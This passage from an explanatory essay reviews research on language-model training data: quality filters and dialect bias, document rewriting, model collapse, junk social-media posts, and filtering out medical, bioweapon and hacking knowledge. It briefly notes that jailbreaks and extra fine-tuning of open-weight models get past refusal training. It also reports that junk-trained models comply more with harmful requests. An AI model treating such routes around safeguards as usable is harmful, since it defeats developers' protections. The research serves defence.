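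Filters that select for style can favor some groups' writing over others'. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as whether a news source was factually reliable. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) likewise warns that classifiers may remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language.

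Newer filters have the same problem. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were generally worse than those trained on FineWeb at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. They were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers. A developer who filters this way may get a model that does well in exams but has been trained on less text that resembles what many of its users write.

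*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text to sound like Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier enough to get it into the training data. A confident, well-organised article full of errors may therefore be more likely to be included than a correct but badly written forum post.

### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

A filter has to keep or drop a whole page, so it loses a good explanation if the rest of the thread is abusive or contains someone's phone number, whereas rewriting the page can preserve the explanation.

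In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each document and asked it to remove unwanted content while changing as little else as possible. They focused mainly on the large amount of text that people write outside the public web, which developers avoid partly because a trained model might reveal private information.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on more than 20,000 sentences covering 108 kinds of personal information, such as driving-licence numbers. Some sentences contained the same digits in a harmless context, such as a scientific measurement. A commercial detection service caught 53% of the private items, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, removed 99%. Of what Gemini changed, 80% was actually private, compared with 52% for the service. Smaller models caught nearly as many private items but changed far more harmless text. The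 researchers also report that rewriting made highly toxic conversations much less toxic while keeping useful information.

By one estimate, rewriting text takes up to about a third of the computing needed to train on the same data. For each token, training takes one pass through the model to make a prediction, then roughly twice as much computing to work out how to change the weights. Rewriting needs only the prediction step. Developers can also reuse the rewritten text to train later models.

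Rewriting can also help a model learn more from good text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had a model rephrase factual passages in different styles and from different perspectives, then checked that each new version kept the original meaning. In one test, an early version of Kimi K2 that trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly. Training once on each of ten rephrased versions raised this to 28.9%. The facts were the same, so the varied wording seems to have made them easier to learn or recall.

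Rewriting can add only so much, because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a fixed model can't generate more information than its training data contained. If a Reddit thread repeats a misconception, a faithful rewrite will improve the prose but keep the misconception. A rewriting model could correct it, but only by using what it had learned from other sources. Rewriting can therefore make correct answers more common in the training text, but it doesn't by itself take a model beyond the knowledge people have pooled. It can also spread the rewriting model's own mistakes, which would tend to be the same throughout the text, whereas the mistakes of many commenters vary.

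### Model collapse

If models train on text from other models, errors might build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate a new dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

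With no human text after the first round of training, later models became worse at predicting real articles, and their writing became nonsensical. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Models that also trained on a random 10% of the original text in every round got only slightly worse.

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare text disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses an unusual but correct argument, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 sentences to train the next one. The chance that none of them contains the argument is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, the argument is missing from the next model's training data, so that model can't reproduce it. A low temperature, which removed rare blunders from the chess models' play,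 would speed up this loss because it favours common continuations.

The experiment replaced most or all of the human text in each round, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained small language models on short children's stories, had them write more stories, and trained new models on the results. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when the new stories were added to the original ones and all the earlier synthetic ones.

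They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each round replaces the data, the error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, it is at most

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the first error. After ten rounds the error is therefore ten times as large with replacement and at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes have less and less effect.

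A model can avoid a runaway decline and still stop improving. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analysed simple models trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data, and found that even 1% of synthetic data can eventually stop larger training sets from improving the model. Errors in the synthetic part set a minimum for the total error, and more text of the same kind doesn't lower it. How much this matters depends on how good the synthetic text is.

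Rewriting is also safer than the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied, because each output starts from a different human document. Jiang and colleagues argue that starting this way preserves much of the variety of real text, whereas repeated sampling from a model tends to return its most common patterns.

Developers have less control over synthetic text that other people put on the web. For DCLM, Li and colleagues used only pages that Common Crawl had collected by the end of 2022, partly to avoid large amounts of machine-written text. This cutoff keeps the data cleaner, but a model trained only on those pages would have no information about later events. Olmo 3's developers accepted the risk of including more machine-written text and used pages collected up to the end of 2024.

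## Whether low-quality text makes models worse

A filter can improve a model even if the text it removes is harmless, because training on a useless page takes computing time that could go to a better one. Whether low-quality text also does damage is a separate question, and the results of two recent experiments seem to conflict. In one, a small amount of viral social-media text made finished chat models worse at reasoning. In the other, models trained on completely unfiltered web pages ended up better than models trained on filtered ones.

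### Extra training on viral posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights further next-token training, called continual pretraining. The text came from about a million posts on Twitter, now X.

They defined junk in two ways. The first used length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second used content. GPT-4o mini sorted posts into high-quality ones and junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

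Each training set had about 1.22 million tokens, because the collection contained only that many tokens of long, ignored posts. The models went through the posts three times and then trained on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, since training on raw posts weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. The original models also trained on those 5,000 examples to keep the comparison fair.

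The table shows how Llama 3 8B's scores changed as the share of engagement-based junk in its training data rose. The science questions come from the harder part of ARC, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice personality test about what to do in everyday situations. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original model | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
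|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. Its score on the science questions fell 14.9 points when junk went from 0% to 100%, while the three Qwen models lost between 3.9 and 6.7. Junk defined by content did less harm. It lowered Llama's science score from 76.6 to 67.7, and the loss disappeared when a fifth of the posts were good.

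Xing and colleagues attribute most of the wrong answers to what they call thought-skipping, in which the model answered without reasoning, answered without a plan, or left out steps it had planned. Viral posts rarely contain step-by-step reasoning, so a model recently trained to predict them may have learned to leave it out. The scores fit this explanation. When Llama answered the same questions without writing out its reasoning, training on junk lowered its score by only 4.6 points, from 46.2 to 41.6.

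That smaller drop suggests that the model lost something besides the habit. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers made them worse. Criticism from GPT-4o mini helped, and after six rounds the model skipped steps about as rarely as the original had, but the stronger model was then supplying some of the reasoning.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. After training on 50,000 instruction examples instead of 5,000, the junk-trained Llama was still 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on a set of long-context tests. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less. But these are small amounts of training by a developer's standards, since Olmo 3's midtraining alone used about 40,000 times as much text. The instruction examples also came from Alpaca, an early dataset with mostly short answers, so they may be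 poorly suited to retraining a model to reason at length.

### How much of the damage comes from the junk

The comparison posts also made Llama worse, so the junk can't have caused the whole decline. To separate the causes, Xing and colleagues repeated the procedure with equal amounts of ordinary web pages from C4 and of randomly chosen posts. In the table, the long-context score is the average of 13 tests. The last column measures how much the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

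| Text used for the extra training | Science questions | Long-context tests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered the science score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop that followed training on the viral posts. A large part of the apparent "brain rot" on this test therefore comes from training a finished assistant on more raw text of almost any kind. The viral posts still did clearly more harm than the web pages, especially on the long-context tests.

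Some of that extra harm comes from the length of the posts. A model that trains only on very short posts gets no practice at using information from thousands of tokens earlier. When the researchers selected posts by length alone, training on the short ones lowered the long-context score by 16.9 points compared with training on the long ones, nearly as much as the 18.7-point drop under the full definition of junk.

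Popularity had a separate effect that is harder to explain. Training on posts selected only for being popular lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with training on posts that nobody had engaged with, while selecting by length lowered it by 10 points. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the comparison posts, and their writers referred to themselves more often. They also included fewer exact duplicates, 5.1% compared with 14.1%. The experiment doesn't show which differences mattered.

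The personality results attracted the most attention and are the weakest part of the study. Fortune (2025) reported that junk had brought out the models' "darkest traits", while noting that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. Psychopathy scores rose sharply only in Llama 3 8B. More than half of that rise, from 2.2 to 39.7, followed training on the supposedly harmless posts, and the score was lower with 50% junk than with none. The two Qwen 2.5 models scored 1.1 and 12.2 after junk training, and Qwen3 4B fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on pure junk.

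The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each batch of text changes the weights. At a tenth of the usual rate in this experiment, training on junk lowered Llama's score on the long-context tests by 4.3 points instead of 18.7. At ten times the usual rate, the score fell to 40.3 even with the comparison posts, and to 11.6 with junk.

Xing and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion about X to other platforms. They point out that Reddit organises posts by topic and its threads may contain longer arguments and explanations. Their results are therefore poor evidence for the popular claim that Reddit makes AI stupid. However, the results suggest that developers should be careful about updating a finished model with a stream of short posts.

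### Training on the unfiltered web

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models from scratch to find which version of the web gives the best result with unlimited computing power. Their title refers to Sutton's 2019 essay because they suspect that more computing power will make hand-designed filters unnecessary, like other products of researchers' intuition.

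They took a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it:

- a filter that requires a few common English words, which kept 50.4% of the text
- a filter against repeated lines and phrases, which kept 45.3%
- a filter for English, which kept 28.2%
- the full set of rules behind a dataset called RefinedWeb, which kept 13%
- DCLM's complete procedure, including its quality classifier, which kept 2.1%.

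For each version, the researchers varied the model's size and the length of training to find the lowest loss they could reach. They measured the loss on three separate collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts. All three are cleaner than the raw web, so the tests should have favoured the filtered data.

Small models did better with filters. A model with 15 million weights trained on the unfiltered pages never caught up with those trained on the first four filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. But with 330 million weights or more, and enough passes through the text, models trained on the unfiltered pages did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a model with a billion weights trained on the unfiltered pages. Scores on three easy benchmarks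 were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

The filtered models did worse partly because they ran out of text. DCLM's procedure left about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model with a billion weights. When Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM's data, training on the unfiltered pages still gave better results. Much of the discarded text also wasn't junk in the ordinary sense. The English filter alone removed more than 70% of the sample, presumably including many good pages in other languages.

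To test worse material, the researchers added two kinds of artificial junk to the unfiltered sample: invented words made of random letters, and extra web pages with their words in random order. Either kind made the smallest model worse. In the model with 330 million weights, adding up to several times as much shuffled text as real text eventually lowered the loss. With eight times as much, the loss at 100 billion tokens was still higher than without the shuffled text, but it was still falling.

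Shuffled text still contains some useful information. A scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still has "France" and "Paris" in the same sentence, which is some evidence that they are connected. The random strings contain no such information, and larger models mostly learned to ignore them.

The one lasting harm from training with shuffled pages was that the model lost its advantage in predicting the first token of a document, when no earlier text shows whether the page is shuffled. The problem goes away a few words later, when there is enough text to distinguish a shuffled page from a normal one.

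### How much computing it would take

Unfiltered web text is the better choice only with far more training compute than is used today. A model with a billion weights did better on the unfiltered sample than on RefinedWeb's filtered version after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, three passes when it had 2 billion and ten when it had 10 billion. With a larger pool, unfiltered text therefore needs a larger model as well as longer training to give better results.

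Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl. They estimate that leaving out RefinedWeb's filters would start to help at about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in training. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about $5\times10^{26}$, one two-thousandth as many, and cite a forecast that such runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030.

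One version of the estimate assumes 600 training tokens per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so $10^{30}$ operations would train a model with roughly 17 trillion weights on about $10^{16}$ tokens, or some 40 passes through the entire archive. The estimate also extends a trend from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large, so it could be far off.

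With ordinary amounts of computing power, the best filter depends on how long training will last. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images to captions and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept about 10% of the pairs. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

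Goyal and colleagues assume that an example loses value each time the model sees it again:

$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $b$ is how useful the example is the first time, $k$ is how many times the model has seen it, and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves its usefulness. If $\tau$ is 5, an excellent example keeps a quarter of its original usefulness after the model has seen it ten times. A mediocre example that is new to the model would then be the better choice, even if it is only a third as useful as the excellent one was at first.

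Repetition is still useful before that point. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that, with some changes to the training settings, language models could learn more from up to ten passes through strictly filtered text than from one pass through a dataset ten times as large. They also got better datasets by choosing how often to repeat each document instead of repeating all equally. The finding about ten passes is consistent with Mohri and colleagues' result, because good text keeps much of its value over that many repetitions.

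Filtering can also make a model worse for a reason unrelated to repetition. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. Gao suspected that quality scores only roughly measure what helps a model, so selecting very strongly for high scores eventually favors text that scores well but doesn't help.

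### Why size helps, and when junk crowds out knowledge

Mohri and colleagues use a very simple model to explain why large networks can tolerate junk. Imagine that a network has to learn several kinds of text, and that its size limits it to $r$ separate patterns. If the kinds of text are easy to tell apart, the smallest error it can reach is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2+\text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of patterns in the data and $\sigma_j^2$ is the importance of the $j$th most important one for reducing the error. That depends partly on how common the pattern is. The best the network can do is learn the top $r$ patterns and miss the rest.

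Suppose product listings have an importance of 5, chemistry 3 and music history 1. A network with room for only one pattern learns the product listings, because they are so common. Deleting the listings from the training data lets it learn chemistry instead. A network with room for three patterns learns all of them, so deleting the listings doesn't help it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much junk text reduces the knowledge a model stores. They trained small models on invented biographies, with facts such as birthdays and employers, and calculated how many bits of information the models had stored. A model stored about 2 bits per weight after around 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures.

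They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. Extra training narrowed the gap, but even after 1,000 exposures, which took 80 times as much training, the models stored 1.3 times less than they did after 100 exposures without junk.

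This junk was correctly spelled, grammatical and no less true than the useful biographies. It did so much harm because it looked exactly like them, and nothing in the text showed which people would appear again in training. Two variations support this explanation. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, and putting a special marker before each useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

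The marker worked without any explanation of what it meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the website's name before each page in real training data, so that a model could learn on its own which sites are worth remembering. A quality filter makes a similar distinction but deletes the worse pages instead of labelling them.

Invented biographies test only how well a model memorizes facts. A model can also learn grammar, style and ways of arguing from real web pages, even those whose facts it will never need. The factor of 20 is therefore a poor estimate of a real web crawl's effect on a model. But it does show that a well-written page can still waste a small model's capacity, for example if it lists the serial numbers of obscure products.

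### False text that looks reliable

Making a model larger or training it longer doesn't protect it from errors that look just like true statements. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. Unlike shuffled words, that sentence contains no sign that anything is wrong with it.

They work out when a filter would help with such errors, assuming that a large, well-trained model gives each answer as often as it appears on similar training pages. Let $p$ be the share of relevant pages with the right answer. If a filter keeps a share $t$ of those pages and a share $f$ of the pages with wrong answers, the model's chance of being right becomes

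$$p'=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

So the filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the right pages than of the wrong ones. In the earlier example, 70% of writers name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30% name Sydney. A filter that keeps 90% of the right pages and 45% of the wrong ones raises the model's chance of being right from 70% to 82%. If it instead keeps 45% of the right pages and 90% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 54%.

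Filters that mostly judge style could do either, depending on whether careless writing and mistakes go together.

Mohri and colleagues think this kind of false text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages containing rare terms from exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the right answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and 0. They also checked medical genetics, but few people hold strong mistaken views about its details, so diet or vaccines would be a harder test.

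### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments changed different things, so their results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Any account of how the results fit together is provisional, because nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed critique of either experiment.

The most important difference between the experiments is whether the models still trained on good text. In the web experiment, the unfiltered pool included every page that a filter would have kept, and the models kept training on those pages. In the pure-junk condition of the X experiment, the extra training contained no good text. With 20% junk, Llama's scores on the science questions and on finding common words were within a point of its scores with no junk, as the web experiment would suggest.

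The order of the text matters too. The posts in each condition contained about a five-millionth as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Scattered through a training run of that size, they would presumably have had no measurable effect. They had a large effect because they came after the model's original training, when it had already learned to be an assistant. Good text also has more effect when it comes last. The junk-trained Llama scored 29.6 on the long-context tests after the posts alone, and training on 5,000 instruction examples then brought it back up to 71.8. Developers usually put their best text near the end of base-model training and follow it with extensive post-training, the reverse of the order in the X experiment.

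Size gave much less protection in the X experiment than in the web experiment. After training on pure junk, a Llama model with 70 billion weights fell 5 points from its original score on the science questions without written reasoning, and the 8-billion-weight model fell 5.9. Xing and colleagues report no result for the larger model trained on the comparison posts, so some of its loss may come from the extra training itself. A large network can store good and bad text separately while it learns from both, but its behavior can still change if it later trains only on bad text.

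The researchers also measured different things. Mohri and colleagues tested how well base models, which have had no post-training, predict clean text and answer easy questions. A model could do well on those tests and still be ruder or more willing to help with a harmful request. Xing and colleagues tested finished assistants, whose scores depend heavily on whether they follow instructions and show their reasoning.

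A single experiment could directly test whether the order of the training data matters. Researchers would train three copies of a model from scratch on the same web pages and viral posts, with the posts at the beginning for one copy, spread throughout for another and at the end for the third. All three would then get the same post-training. If only the third copy reasoned worse, the cause would be the timing of the posts, and their presence in the data would matter little.

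## What happens when a subject is filtered out

Quality filters remove text that is badly written or uninformative. Developers sometimes also remove clear, accurate text to keep a model from learning what it says, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. Experiments that filter out a subject also provide evidence about how much of a model's ability in that subject comes from reading about it.

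The more common safeguard is to train an assistant to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of such refusals in post-training. This changes its answers, but what it learned in pretraining is still in its weights. Users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past refusals. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, people can also undo the refusal training by training the model a little more. A model trained without text on the subject can reveal much less about it, even when it doesn't refuse.

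### Removing medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop language models from learning medicine without making them worse at biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Biology was a demanding check because it overlaps so much with medicine.

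They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages. Some models trained on all of it. For the others, the researchers took out the medicine in one of three ways:

- leaving out every page that a classifier labelled as medical
- masking, in which the model reads the medical tokens but training ignores its predictions of them
- token removal, in which a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

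Masking is a small change to the loss. If $m_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, the total penalty for a page becomes

$$-\sum_t (1-m_t)\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

so a wrong guess about a medical token costs the model nothing. Token removal does the same and also hides the token from the predictions that follow.

Filtering individual tokens makes sense because text that teaches a subject is often scattered across pages about other things. On a page about hydroponic farming, a filter might need to remove only the sentence about salmonella. Radford had seen the effect of such fragments before with GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

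Labelling billions of tokens by hand would be impossible, so Rathi and Radford started from Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, they found 600 features that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not only "catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which took little enough compute to run on the whole training set.

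In the largest models, removing individual tokens had a far bigger effect than removing whole documents. A model trained with token removal predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, while a model trained with document removal matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

These factors can be converted into model sizes. The amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of weights, so computing rose roughly with the square of a model's size. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-weight model with document removal did about as well as a 330-million-weight model trained on unfiltered text, and the one with token removal did about as well as a 20-million-weight model trained on unfiltered text. The smallest model in the experiment had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 presumably comes from extending the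 measured trend to smaller models and is best read as "thousands".

The exam results don't depend on that extrapolation. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities held up, and token filtering lowered biology scores only slightly. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded written answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered one (the paper gives both figures). One filtered model wrongly stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

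These models were trained on plenty of biology text but still couldn't answer medical questions. At least at this size, training on a related subject did little to make up for the missing medical text.

### Why filtering works better on larger models

Both document and token filtering became more effective as the models grew. The loss on a given kind of text usually falls as a power of the training computing, $C$. Write the unfiltered model's loss on medical text as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered model's as $bC^{-\beta}$. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models improved more slowly, so $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. If an unfiltered model needs computing $C'$ to match a filtered one that used $C$, then

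$$\frac{C}{C'}=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

This ratio grows with $C$. For example, if $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, 100 times as much computing would make the ratio 10 times as large. This is probably because a longer training run on unfiltered text includes more medical text, while a longer run on filtered text includes more text on other subjects, which helps with medical articles only up to a point.

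The trend might not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Mistakes in the labels matter for the same reason. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Suppose a trillion tokens include 100 billion about medicine. A cautious filter might remove 90% of the medical tokens and 2% of the others, leaving 10 billion and 882 billion. An aggressive one might remove 99% and 30%, leaving 1 billion and 630 billion. The aggressive filter leaves a tenth as much medical text as the cautious one but still keeps most of the other text. In the experiments, aggressive filtering brought large enough models close to the best combination of poor medical ability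 and good general ability, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Token removal made refusals easier to teach, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might fail to recognise it. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely declined ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This distinction is crude, and the filtered models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to set different rules for different parts of a missing subject.

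### Filtering biology and weapons knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models and a subject closer to the real concern: they tried to keep the models from learning facts related to biological threats. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

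The filter worked in two steps. First, a simple search flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents were not flagged. A small classifier then identified which of the flagged documents were actually a problem. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

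In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining ones. In the milder version, they used the classifier to check the flagged midtraining documents and put nearly half of them back.

A model can score well above chance on WMDP, the standard benchmark, without knowing the subject, because each question has four choices and always picking the longest scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that hid the choices and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests showed no noticeable drop.

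The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors and added the rewritten papers to the midtraining data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about how people write about the subject to guess better.

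Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

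The two results are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so a filter had little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on test documents and still filter training data badly. They compared several classifiers on documents written by a model, and the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than models trained without any filter. The small classifier alone worked better. The test documents presumably differed from real web pages, which made Sonnet look more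 reliable than it was.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model trained on filtered data can still use information about the missing subject if it looks it up. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 biology questions with and without a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well when they had the passage. A post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text reduced the ability to answer from the passage, so filtering and this method complement each other.

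In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered less than it might seem, because anyone with a search tool could read the dangerous text without the model's help. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since changed his mind. He notes that he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, a person who can find a scientific paper may still gain a lot from a model that can read it and plan the next step. He now worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and argues that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe.

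In both *Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtered models were much harder to retrain on the missing subject than models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. Retraining a filtered model is still possible, though, and anyone who downloads a model can keep training it.

A commenter on O'Brien's page raises a different objection, that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry. Abreu and colleagues' model did something similar with invented facts, though not reliably. Rathi and Radford's models show little sign of reconstructing medicine, but they are very small by 2026 standards and lacked the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning now develops. So filtering could become less effective as models get better at reasoning, even if it becomes more effective as they get larger.

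Removing enough text to prevent such reconstruction could mean removing much of chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues found that these two subjects suffered most when they made their filter too aggressive. Some dangerous skills may also have no clear boundary with useful ones, since finding a weakness in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one.

### What developers say about their own data

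Several large developers have said that they filter dangerous text, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

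Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. If a vetted laboratory needs a model with advanced virology knowledge, the developer has to train a second one, which would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

The post describes an alternative to filtering from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The method adds a separate group of artificial neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology module changes. The developer can later delete that module or leave it in place for trusted users. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one training run produces 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted modules.

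In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject, and the gap between models with and without the module widened with size. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model it has released and says it may never do so. It also acknowledges that modules and filters may both be unable to separate some dangerous abilities from general knowledge.

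In October 2026, Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, while trying to keep its general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the figures.

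The filtered model still scored 81%, higher than its predecessor, so it was far from ignorant of the subject. One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Another may be the stage at which Moonshot filtered. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from midtraining and reinforcement learning. If it left the pretraining text alone, the model could still have learned a lot about security from the web.

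### The same filters in a censor's hands

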